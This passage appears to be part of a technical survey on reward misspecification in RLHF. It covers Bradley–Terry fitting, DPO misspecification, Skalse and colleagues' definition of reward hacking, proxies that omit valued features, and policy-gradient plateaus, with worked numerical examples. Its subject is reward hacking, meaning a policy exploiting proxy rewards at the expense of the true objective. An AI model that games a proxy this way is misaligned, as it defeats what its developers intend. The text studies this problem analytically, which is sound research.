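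Pairwise choices may not reveal that raters disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the types of rater in a population requires rankings of at least three outputs, so pairwise choices are not enough. For example, if half the raters rank three outputs A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, each output wins half of its comparisons, just as if everyone chose at random. Only full rankings would show that nobody puts B first.

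Sometimes people's choices also don't match any set of scores. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because different qualities stand out in different comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry fit still converges. When choices are close to even, it converges to a least-squares compromise between the pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data, and this compromise can reverse a ranking.

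For example, suppose A is the best output, B the second best and C the worst, and people look closely only when they compare B with C. They choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 52% and B over C 88%. The majority is right about every pair, but with equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted reward puts B 0.46 above A because B wins more often overall. If 90% of the comparisons were between A and B, and the rest were split equally between the other two pairs, A would have the highest fitted reward.

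### A small fitting loss and a bad maximum

Suppose people follow the rule and the reward model is almost perfect. The fitting loss averages over sampled outputs, so an error on a rare output hardly affects it. But the policy moves towards whichever outputs score highest, even if they were rare in the data.

Suppose a reference policy produces outputs with a true reward of 0 or 1 equally often, except that one output in a million is X, which has a true reward of −5. The reward model scores X at 10 and everything else correctly. Only about two comparisons in a million include X, so the error adds about 0.00002 to a fitting loss of 0.64. A test on 10,000 fresh comparisons would have a 98% chance of not including X.

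X is still the global maximum of the reward model. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

| Policy | Probability of X | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best for β = 1 | 1.2% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Best for β = 0.5 | 99.1% | 9.92 | −4.95 |

At β = 1, the policy is better than the reference despite the error. Halving the penalty makes the policy almost as bad as possible, even though the fitting loss is the same.

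A bound on the gap between proxy and true reward needs a second quantity, which measures how far the policy has moved. Let L be the reward model's mean squared error over the reference policy's outputs, and let C(π) be the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the outputs of the new policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|proxy reward − true reward| ≤ √(C(π)·L).

Here L is only 0.000225, but C rises from 1 at the reference to about 138 at β = 1 and 983,000 at β = 0.5. The bound on the gap is therefore 0.18 at β = 1 and 14.9 at β = 0.5, and both bounds are almost equal to the actual gap. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound that depends on the same two quantities, the error on the training distribution and a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution.

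A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy. If the proxy's error is at most ν on every output, the policy that maximises the proxy has a regret of at most 2ν, by the bound in the section on shared local minima. A small average error over sampled outputs does not guarantee this.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, whose subtitle gives the conclusion that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) report in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Fluri and colleagues measure performance by normalised regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible value divided by the distance between the best and worst possible values. In the example, a policy that always produces X has a normalised regret of 1, the maximum. Making X rarer reduces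 the fitting loss further but leaves its regret unchanged.

One remedy is to give more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's outputs, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* does. This helps only if the data contain such comparisons.

Gradient ascent might never find X. At the reference policy, an output with a probability of one in a million contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so gradient ascent would move towards X slowly unless training on similar outputs also made X more likely.

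### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could make a policy worse. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' expected total rewards under the two functions. In other words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other.

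In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward to cleaning the attic alone than to cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it, because no set of rooms then has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another.

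That safety disappears once the robot can choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all small changes to its probabilities, then two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy in the set identically or one of them is constant across the set. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so if two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because they also contain an open set. But for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, every reward forms an unhackable pair with at least one reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

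The theorem shows that some step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, but a search may never take it. Suppose the robot cleans each of the three rooms with probability 0.5, and the proxy again rewards only the attic and the bedroom. Changing the probabilities to 0.6 for the attic, 0.5 for the bedroom and 0 for the third room would raise the proxy from 1.0 to 1.1 and lower the true reward from 1.5 to 1.1, so the pair is hackable. But gradient ascent on the proxy raises the first two probabilities to 1 and leaves the third alone, so the true reward rises steadily to 2.5.

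Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, one with the higher proxy reward and the other with the higher true reward, whether or not any training run moves between them. They make no assumption about the path of optimisation, and they warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Later papers sometimes turn their definition into a claim about what training does. For instance, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes to them a definition in which optimising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward.

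The definition of unhackability comes closer to what a designer wants to know when it is applied to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to two, the reference policy and the best policy for the learned reward. If the learned and true rewards are an unhackable pair on these two policies, and the best policy for the learned reward has a higher learned reward than the reference policy, then its true reward is no lower than the reference policy's.

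Even a known reversal may be harmless. Marklund and colleagues point out that hackability does not determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Regret has the same weakness, since a policy can fall short of the best one and still be better than having no AI system. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value is that of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a Minecraft world whose blocks are arranged at random. A result is η-catastrophic if it loses at least a fraction η of the distance from the baseline down to the orthogonal value. In their grid example, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so any result at or below about 3.9 is η-catastrophic for η = 0.5. The definition measures how bad an outcome is, but it does not predict which outcome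 a search will reach.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy to the comparisons directly. It reverses the formula for the best policy under the penalty. If that policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β), then

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant,

so every policy implies a reward. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and minimises it over the policy's parameters.

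The reversal assumes that the policy class contains every distribution over outputs, but no network of practical size can represent them all. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the reward closest to the true one among those the class can imply, weighting each pair of outputs by how often it is compared in the data. If no policy in the class implies the true reward, the result depends on those weights.

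Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2 (best), 1 (middling) and 0 (poor). A single parameter θ sets their probabilities, in proportion to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so making the middling response more likely makes the best one less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, where the average reward is 1. The table gives the solutions for β = 1, with the remaining comparisons split equally between the other two pairs.

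| Method | Share of comparisons between middling and poor | θ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | one third | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| DPO | 65% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 90% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DPO | almost all | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Two-stage, with an exact reward model | any | −1.00 | 1.42 |

If most comparisons are between the middling response and the poor one, DPO mainly fits that preference. It raises the probability of the middling response and, because the policy class is restricted, lowers the probability of the best one. This happens at the surrogate's only minimum, since the loss is convex in θ, and it happens even with unlimited, error-free data.

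Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a freely adjustable correction to the implied reward of each response in the data, and penalises any correction that would change the solution of two-stage training. After training on general preference data, the language model Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of a hard multiple-choice test correctly with AuxDPO, 27.1% with DPO and 25.4% with neither. Misspecification may not explain DPO's lower score, because the corrections could help in other ways.

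Two-stage training can suffer when the reward class is too small. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare it with DPO when each method reaches the global optimum of its objective. Two-stage training does at least as well if only the policy class is too small, while DPO does at least as well if only the reward class is too small, because it avoids the faulty reward model. If both classes are too small, either method can win. They tested this on GPT-2 models with 774 million parameters, weakening the policy by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last layers. The results matched the predictions, though the experiments used a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training.

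Shi and colleagues also argue that the policy class is more likely than the reward model class to be too small. A reward model scores a finished text, while a policy must choose each word according to how good the possible continuations are, and the function this requires is usually more complicated.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* offers a similar explanation for a performance gap that matching reward and policy classes cannot explain. It proves that, under idealised assumptions, both methods have the same solutions when these classes match. In its summarisation experiments, however, a policy with 1.4 billion parameters beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time after ordinary DPO, and 56.1% after training on new outputs ranked by a reward model. Both methods used the same comparisons, starting model and number of gradient steps, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. The paper suggests that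 simple reward models are easier to learn, and that training against them narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward.

DPO's loss also has directions in which it is flat. It depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) explains that both probabilities can therefore fall together without penalty. Suppose the preferred response's probability falls from 20% to 2% and the other's from 10% to 0.1%. The ratio rises from 2 to 20, which lowers the loss, while the total probability of all other responses grows from 70% to 97.9%. The comparison gives no information about the quality of those responses. The gradient also shrinks as the ratio grows, so there is little pressure to raise the preferred response's probability again.

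*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) warns more generally, without formal analysis, that a preference objective may be flat or have several maximisers far apart when the policy class is too small. Gopalan and colleagues' example has neither problem, so their result is evidence of a bad global minimum, not of a search stuck in a local one.

### Proxies that omit something valuable

Assuming more about the proxy makes it possible to prove more about where optimisation leads. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) consider a proxy that includes only some of the features people value. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* sets out their model and criticises its main condition.

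A state of the world is a list of features, each with a lower bound. True utility increases with every feature, and the proxy increases with each feature it counts. The resources a state requires also increase with every feature and must stay within a fixed limit. Optimisation is any sequence of states within this limit that converges to the maximum of the proxy. At that maximum, every omitted feature is at its lower bound. Otherwise, reducing it would free resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts, which would raise the proxy further.

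In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x = y = 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. The proxy is highest at x = 4.25 and y = 0, so maximizing it from a starting point of (3, 3) lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is that, for any level of utility, the states within budget that reach at least that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set when the lower bounds on features are ignored. They prove that this holds if and only if optimising any proxy can drive true utility arbitrarily low. That is, for any proxy and any level of utility, there is an omitted feature whose lower bound, if low enough, guarantees that true utility eventually settles at or below that level. For example, if beauty could fall to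 −10, true utility at the proxy's maximum would be −5.7.

Neth objects that compactness is too weak, because it does not guarantee harm under the lower bounds that actually apply. Starting from (2, 2), the same optimisation improves utility from 4 to 4.25, though it may pass through a better point on the way. A search that raises x alone until the budget runs out reaches (4, 2), where utility is 6, before it starts to reduce beauty.

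Neth also considers compactness too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Replacing x + y with σ(x + y) leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and optimising the proxy still moves the world from (3, 3) to a worse state. But utility now never falls below 0, so compactness fails.

Neth's preferred condition, Actual Balance, holds when some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they were at the start. The condition holds when the starting state is (3, 3) but not when it is (2, 2), and it allows utility to have a lower limit. However, it assumes most of what it is meant to explain, and it is hard to check for anyone who cannot measure the omitted features.

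Both arguments concern the long run, not how quickly the harm arrives. They also don't depend on local optima. In the example, the feasible states form a convex set and the proxy is linear, so every local maximum of the proxy is also a global maximum, and a better optimiser would only reach the bad state sooner.

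## Theory of policy gradient on a proxy reward

A proxy reward whose maximum is at a good policy can still train a policy badly if training takes too long to get there, while a bad maximum does no harm if training never comes near it. Policy gradient updates a policy's parameters along the gradient of its expected proxy reward. For simple policies, this gradient has a short exact formula that shows which outputs gain probability and how fast.

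### How a softmax policy moves

For a single prompt with a finite list of possible outputs, a softmax policy produces each output y with probability π(y) proportional to the exponential of its score, called the logit. In a linear softmax policy, the logit is the inner product of a fixed feature vector φ(y) with the parameters θ.

Features are orthonormal if each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular. Each logit can then change without affecting the others, as if every output had its own parameter.

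Let r(y) be the proxy reward of an output and V the average proxy reward under the current policy. The difference A(y) = r(y) − V is the output's advantage. Raising the logit of y by a small amount δ raises π(y) by π(y)(1 − π(y))δ and lowers every other probability π(z) by π(z)π(y)δ. The average reward therefore changes by π(y)(r(y) − V)δ, and gradient flow moves the logit at the rate

d(logit of y)/dt = π(y)·A(y).

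A logit grows only while its output's reward is above the policy's average reward V, and it grows in proportion to how often the policy produces that output. The logit of a high-reward output that the policy almost never produces therefore barely changes. Since V never falls under gradient flow, an output whose reward starts below V stays below it, and its logit falls throughout.

The true reward changes according to the inner-product rule from the opening section. Writing A_P for the advantage under the proxy and A_G for the advantage under the true reward,

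d(true reward)/dt = Σ π(y)²·A_P(y)·A_G(y).

An output contributes positively when its proxy and true rewards are both above their averages or both below them. Each contribution is weighted by the square of the output's probability, so an output with a probability of 10% counts a hundred times as much as one with a probability of 1% and the same advantages.

### The covariance law

The covariance condition in the opening section, from *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, is a similar rule for a different kind of update. Each step solves the penalised problem from RLHF with the current policy as the reference, and so multiplies every π(y) by e^(ηr(y)) and rescales, where η is the step size. To first order, the true reward then changes by

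η·Cov(proxy, true) = η·Σ π(y)·A_P(y)·A_G(y).

The paper proves the same formula for the natural gradient on softmax logits, which measures the size of a step by the change in output probabilities rather than in parameters. Both updates weight an output by its probability, whereas plain policy gradient weights it by the square of its probability.

With two outputs, a small penalised step and plain policy gradient always move the true reward in the same direction. If one output has probability p, the covariance between the proxy and true rewards is p(1 − p) times the product of the two reward gaps, and the rate under plain policy gradient is 2p²(1 − p)² times the same product. With three outputs, the directions can differ. Suppose a policy gives a common answer 80% of the time, a good answer 10% and a bad answer 10%. The true reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the others. The proxy is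 the same except that it also gives the common answer 1. The covariance is 0.01, so a small penalised step raises the true reward, but plain policy gradient lowers it at a rate of 0.0046.

The difference comes from the common answer. A penalised step multiplies the probabilities of the common and good answers by the same factor and lowers the bad answer's probability. The ratio of common to good therefore stays at 8 to 1, and repeated steps end with a true reward of one ninth. Under plain policy gradient, the common answer's logit grows eight times as fast as the good answer's, so the good answer loses probability even though no output has a higher proxy reward. Gradient flow eventually drives its probability to zero. Both results maximise the proxy reward, so here the update rule determines which of the many maxima the policy approaches.

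Popular versions of policy gradient, such as PPO and GRPO, also clip updates that would change a probability too much. The paper shows that, for natural-gradient updates, a guarantee of improvement still holds if clipping removes only a small part of the gradient.

### Low reward variance makes the objective flat

Reward variance is the variance of the proxy reward among the outputs the current policy produces. It limits how fast anything can improve. No probability exceeds 1, so π(y)² is at most π(y), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

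|d(true reward)/dt| ≤ (standard deviation of the proxy) × (standard deviation of the true reward).

If the proxy gives nearly the same score to nearly all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, policy gradient barely changes the true reward, however well the proxy ranks those outputs. Outputs with unusual scores contribute little to the change because the policy rarely produces them.

This inequality holds at one instant, and a flat region could in principle be very small. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the slowness lasts. Their theorem covers any network that writes text token by token with a softmax at each step, trained by gradient flow with or without a penalty. To raise the expected reward on any prompt by an amount γ, training needs a time of at least

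c × (average initial reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

This holds whether one measures progress by the proxy, the true reward or any other reward function with values between −1 and 1. Earlier work showed that the gradient shrinks with the reward variance. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once the parameters start to move.

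Without a penalty, the constant c is (1 − e^(−γ/9))/(8L²J²), where L is the maximum length in tokens and J bounds how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. This makes the guarantee weak in absolute terms. For γ = 0.5, L = 100 and J = 1, the variance must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the theorem to guarantee a delay of even one unit of time. The theorem is useful for showing how the guaranteed delay scales with the variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the guaranteed delay is ten times longer.

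Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks correctly, but accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose three equally likely outputs have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Training on a reward model that scores them 0.01, 0 and −0.01 raises the true reward at an initial rate of 0.0022, even though the model ranks every pair correctly. With a model that scores them 1, −1 and 0, which ranks one pair wrong, the initial rate is 0.11, 50 times as fast.

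Razin and colleagues prove that, for policies with a separate logit for every output and any starting policy π, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly. Another model raises it in a time of order 1/π(y), where y is one sufficiently good output. This second model ranks y above the outputs that are worse than it and gets every other pair wrong, so with N outputs it ranks at most a share 2/N of the pairs correctly. With a thousand outputs, its accuracy is at most 0.2%.

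The theorem is not a reason to prefer inaccurate reward models. Razin and colleagues show that fast and slow models exist at almost every level of accuracy, and they note that accurate models are usually less prone to reward hacking after long enough training. When a developer samples several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, only the ranking affects the choice, so accuracy is all that matters and a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

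Multiplying all the scores by 100 would make the slow model in the three-output example identical to the true reward. With exact gradients, the multiplication has the same effect as a larger step size. In practice, developers estimate the gradient from a sample of outputs. When the scores have low variance, most of that estimate may be noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Razin and colleagues therefore leave open how best to raise the variance.

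### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Suppose outputs a and b are equally good. One reward model gives 1 to a and 0 to everything else, and another gives 1 to b and 0 to everything else. If a policy produces a 20% of the time and b once in a million, its reward variance is 0.16 under the model that rewards a and 0.000001 under the model that rewards b. The rewarded output's logit initially grows at these same rates, so the policy trains faster with the model that rewards a. If the probabilities of a and b were swapped, it would train faster with the model that rewards b.

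Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy. They compare two families of policies with the same average true reward, so differences in initial quality don't explain the result. Training takes a bounded time if the policy produces the rewarded output with at least some fixed probability, but a time of at least order T if that probability is at most 1/T². A benchmark that scores reward models without reference to the policy therefore cannot determine which one will train a given policy fastest.

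### A mediocre output can delay the best one

High initial variance does not guarantee fast training, because the variance can collapse later. This can happen even with no proxy error, for example when training directly on the true reward with three outputs whose features are orthonormal.

| Output | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Initial rate of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 1.458 | 0.0146 |
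| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.29 | 1.258 | 0.365 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.70 | −0.542 | −0.379 |

The average reward is −0.458, so both the best and the mediocre output are well above it. But the mediocre output is 29 times as likely as the best one, and its logit grows about 25 times as fast. Following gradient flow numerically gives roughly these results:

| Time | Best | Mediocre | Bad | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
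| 0 | 1.0% | 29% | 70% | −0.46 |
| 2.5 | 1.0% | 75% | 24% | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.2% | 99% | 0.8% | 0.79 |
| 3,500 | 0.04% | 99.95% | 0.01% | 0.80 |
| 13,700 | 50% | 50% | almost 0 | 0.90 |

The best output's probability rises slightly at first, while the bad output is losing much of its probability, and then falls to about a twenty-fifth of its initial value. Most of the improvement in reward happens in the first few units of time. The reward rises quickly to 0.8 and then appears flat for thousands of units.

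If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the same as the bad one, the average proxy reward starts at −0.98. Only the best output's logit grows, initially at a rate of 0.0198, while the logits of the mediocre and bad outputs initially fall at rates of 0.0058 and 0.014. The true reward reaches 0.9 after about 40 units of time instead of 13,700, so the error makes training more than 300 times faster.

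The initial reward variance, 0.69 under the true reward and 0.04 under the faulty proxy, would have predicted the opposite. But during the run on the true reward, the variance falls to about 0.0003, because almost every output the policy then produces has the same reward. Shang and colleagues make this point about their own theorem, in which the faulty proxy also starts with the lower variance.

### The theorem on mediocre outputs

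Shang and colleagues bound the training time in terms of p₀, the starting probability of the best output. They assume orthonormal features, a mediocre output with a positive reward, and bad outputs that all share a reward of zero or less. The policy must start with most of its probability on the mediocre output, a little on the bad ones and very little on the best one. Training on the true reward then takes time at least on the order of p₀^(−14/13) to come within a chosen distance ε of the best reward, where ε is less than the gap between the best and mediocre rewards. Training on a proxy that gives the mediocre output the lowest reward takes time at most on the order of p₀^(−1) to get that close. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p₀ approaches zero.

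The exponent 14/13 comes from a bound on the best output's decline. While the average reward is below the mediocre output's reward, the mediocre output's logit grows faster than the best output's, and the best output loses probability. Shang and colleagues show that this probability shrinks at least in proportion to the seventh root of 1 − π(mediocre). Ignoring constants, let γ = p₀^(14/13), so that p₀ = γ^(13/14). By the time the average reward is within √γ of the mediocre reward, 1 − π(mediocre) is of order √γ, and its seventh root is γ^(1/14). The best output's probability is then at most of order γ^(13/14) × γ^(1/14) = γ. The policy keeps concentrating on the mediocre output until the average reward is within γ of the mediocre reward. Near such a policy, the gradient is so small that escaping takes time of at least order 1/γ = p₀^(−14/13).

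With the faulty proxy, the mediocre output has a negative advantage throughout. Only the best output's logit can grow, so its probability rises from the start.

The theorem's constants are far from practical. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the assumptions require p₀ to be below about one in a million and the bad outputs to have a combined probability between 4% and 8%. With ε = 0.1, the proved lower bound for one run exceeds the proved upper bound for the other only if p₀ is below about 10⁻⁷⁸. So the theorem does not cover the worked example, which puts 70% on the bad output and 1% on the best, though the example shows the same mechanism.

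The true delay can be much longer than the bound. In the worked example, the best output's probability falls roughly as the square root of 1 − π(mediocre), not the seventh root. With three outputs and a small p₀, the policy takes a time of about

m₀b₀(r_med − r_bad) / (6(r_best − r_med)²p₀²)

to leave the mediocre output, where m₀ and b₀ are the starting probabilities of the mediocre and bad outputs. This approximation gives 15,000 for the example, close to the 13,700 found numerically. Lowering p₀ from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the run on the true reward to about 1.5 million units, while the run with the faulty proxy needs about 330. The gap in the reward matters as well, since halving the difference between the best and mediocre rewards makes the stall four times as long.

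### A plateau without a local maximum

In the worked example, the policy is on a plateau, not at a local maximum. With orthonormal features, the gradient has one entry π(y)A(y) for each output. A softmax never makes a probability exactly zero, so all the entries can be zero only if every output has the same reward. Otherwise the objective has no stationary point at finite parameter values. The policy will therefore eventually leave the plateau, which is close to a corner (a policy that always gives one output).

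Bad outputs keep the policy near the mediocre corner of the example for a long time. There, the probability p of the best output grows at a relative rate of about 0.4p − 1.8b, where b is the probability of the bad output. As long as the policy sometimes produces the bad output, the average reward stays below 0.8, so the mediocre output counts as better than average and its logit keeps growing. The best output recovers only once b falls below about 0.22p. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. They say softmax policy gradient converges at a rate of 1/t in the long run but can be exponentially slow near a suboptimal corner.

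Earlier work had found similar stalls. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a simulation in which a policy with a bad starting point spent about eight million iterations near a suboptimal corner of the probability simplex. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs a problem with K actions in which, for step sizes of at most 1, the policy's reward stays at least 0.9 below the best reward for a number of steps proportional to K, and K is extremely large when each action is a whole text.

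Stalls can also compound when a task has several stages. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) studies a chain of states in which the best action at one state yields a high return only after the policy has learned to act well at others. Until then, the best action's logit keeps falling and remains the lowest.

The absence of local maxima depends on the features being orthonormal. When outputs share parameters, true local maxima can appear, as in the earlier five-action example with a single weight. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* proves that their number can grow exponentially when a policy trains on logged data.

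Shared features also change the effect of a mediocre output. In general, the logit of y moves at the rate

Σ π(z)·A(z)·⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩, summed over all outputs z,

so each output pushes the others up or down according to how similar their features are. If the best and mediocre outputs have opposed features, with a negative inner product, every gain for the mediocre output directly lowers the best output's logit. Shang and colleagues prove that the stall then lasts longer and that, from some starting points, the policy never reaches the best output.

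Their conditions hold, for instance, when the rewards are again 1, 0.8 and −1, the features of the best and mediocre outputs have length 1 and an inner product of −0.5, and the bad output's feature has length 0.5 and is perpendicular to both. Suppose the starting logits are −2 for the best output, 1 for the mediocre one and 0.5 for the bad one, which gives probabilities of 3%, 60% and 37%. The best output's logit initially falls at a rate of 0.17 and the bad output's at 0.10. The average reward can reach 0.8 only if the best output becomes nine times as likely as the bad one, which never happens under gradient flow. The parameters θ = βφ(best) would bring the best output's probability arbitrarily close to 1 for large enough β. Gradient flow would also achieve this eventually if the features were orthonormal and the starting probabilities were the same.

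Similar features have the reverse effect, because gains for the mediocre output also raise the best output's logit. If the inner product of the two features is greater than the mediocre feature's squared length but less than the best feature's, training on the true reward takes time at most of order 1/p₀. But a proxy that scores the mediocre output low can now be harmful. Shang and colleagues prove that such a proxy permanently prevents the policy from favouring the best output when the features are similar enough. By their formula, this can happen only if the proxy scores the mediocre output strictly below the bad ones.

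### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use these dynamics to classify a reward model's errors by their effect on the true reward during training.

| Error in the proxy | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful | The proxy's maximum is in the wrong place |
| A bad output that is likelier than the best one scores between the initial average and the best | Harmful | The policy can stall near the bad output |
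| An output scores below the initial average | Usually benign, unless the output is a best one | Its logit generally falls |
| The policy hardly ever produces the wrongly scored output | Benign | The error hardly affects the gradient |
| A mediocre output that is likelier than the best one scores low | Beneficial | The policy avoids a stall |

The second kind of harmful error is the beneficial one with the true and proxy rewards swapped. Suppose the middle output in the worked example has a true reward of −1, but the proxy gives it 0.8. The proxy is still highest at the best output, so a designer who checked only the maximum would miss the error. But training on the proxy keeps the true reward near −1 for more than 13,000 units of time, while training on the true reward would raise it to 0.9 in about 40.

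Accuracy treats all these errors alike. It also doesn't reflect harmful changes that leave every ranking correct, such as shrinking the differences between scores until the variance is tiny. Hackability likewise doesn't account for how a policy moves during training.

The claim that errors on rare outputs are benign holds only for a limited training time. Shang and colleagues compare training on the proxy with training on the true reward and bound how far apart the two policies can drift by time T. For features of length 1 and errors of size 1, their theorem guarantees that the two policies' output probabilities stay within 1% of each other up to T = 1 if the wrongly scored outputs start with a combined probability below about one in a million. For the same guarantee up to T = 5, that starting probability must be below 4 × 10⁻²⁴. After a long enough run, even a very rare output can dominate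 if it has the highest proxy reward.

How long that takes depends on what else the policy can produce. The earlier output X has a probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −5. Suppose the remaining outputs are simplified to two equally likely ones, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy is trained without a penalty. Gradient flow makes the output with a reward of 1, which is good by the true reward but mediocre by the proxy, 99% likely after about 54 units of time. By the formula for three outputs, the policy then takes about 500 million units to move on to X. Because this plateau delays the move to a bad maximum, an optimiser that escaped plateaus more quickly would do damage here, although it would help in the problem where a plateau delays a good policy.

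### Simplifications in the proofs

The theorems on mediocre outputs assume one prompt, linear softmax policies and exact gradients. Razin and colleagues' bound on reward variance allows many prompts and any differentiable network, but it also assumes exact gradients. Their comparisons between reward models require a separate logit for every output.

An exact gradient accounts for every output, however rare, but in practice training estimates the gradient from a sample. At the lowest point of the worked example, a batch of 100 outputs would have only a 4% chance of containing the best one, so most updates would carry no direct information about it.

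A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to answer one prompt can raise or lower the probability of a good answer to another. Within a single prompt, two texts that begin with the same words share most of their computation. Orthonormal features rule out both effects, but the results for opposed and similar features suggest that this sharing could shorten a stall or make it permanent.

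Shang and colleagues' theorems also omit the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the worked example, a penalty of β = 0.1 would stop the policy from becoming nearly deterministic, but it would also shift the optimum to a policy that gives the best output 20% of the time and the mediocre one 80%, for an average true reward of 0.84. A run that reached this policy would have maximized its objective, but its reward would look much like that of a run still stuck on the plateau.

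## Simulations in which the true objective is known

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true objective and can measure it at any point a search reaches. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed using such simulations to study local search. Given a true objective V and a proxy U, both to be maximised, the experimenter samples some points at random and finds others by climbing U from random starting points. The experimenter then compares sampled and searched points with nearly the same U score to see which group scores higher on V.

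The sampled plans and those found by gradient search need matching proxy scores because gradient search is usually a much stronger optimiser than sampling. Sampled plans that pass a test tend to pass narrowly, while plans found by gradient search may pass by a wide margin. Without matching, a difference in results could come from either the kind of search or the amount of optimisation.

Garrabrant suspected that the searched points would be worse. Human approval might be a good test of sampled designs, even from a very large sample, but a poor test of designs that a local search has adjusted to win approval. Many image classifiers have this weakness, since tiny changes to a picture can make them confidently give a wrong answer.

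### Spikes, basins and slopes

The replies to Garrabrant supported both answers. John Maxwell pointed out that if the proxy's error, W = U − V, has many narrow peaks with broad bases, a climb will often end on one, while random sampling will rarely hit one. Another reply argued that good designs may have the broader basins. Many almost-working rockets surround a working one, so a climb can reach it from many starting points. A design that merely tricks its examiner is probably more fragile, and fewer starting points lead to it.

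A one-dimensional example shows how either argument can be right. The starting points are spread evenly over a line of length 10 that contains two hills. The plain hill is 4 wide and rises in straight lines to a proxy score of 1. The spiked hill is 6 wide and rises gently to 0.2, then has a central spike, 0.1 wide, that also reaches 1. Of the sampled points that score 0.9, 97% are on the plain hill, because the spike is so steep that few points on it have that score. A climb that stops at 0.9 ends on the hill where it started, so only 40% of the points found by climbing are on the plain hill.

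| Where the proxy equals the true value (it is zero on the other hill) | Average true value, sampled | Average true value, searched |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hill | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Spiked hill | 0.03 | 0.54 |

Maxwell also gave a more general answer in terms of slopes. Since ∇U = ∇V + ∇W, a climb up U mostly follows whichever of V and W is steeper. Even when W is steeper, a small step up U from a random point raises V on average if the slopes of V and W are uncorrelated.

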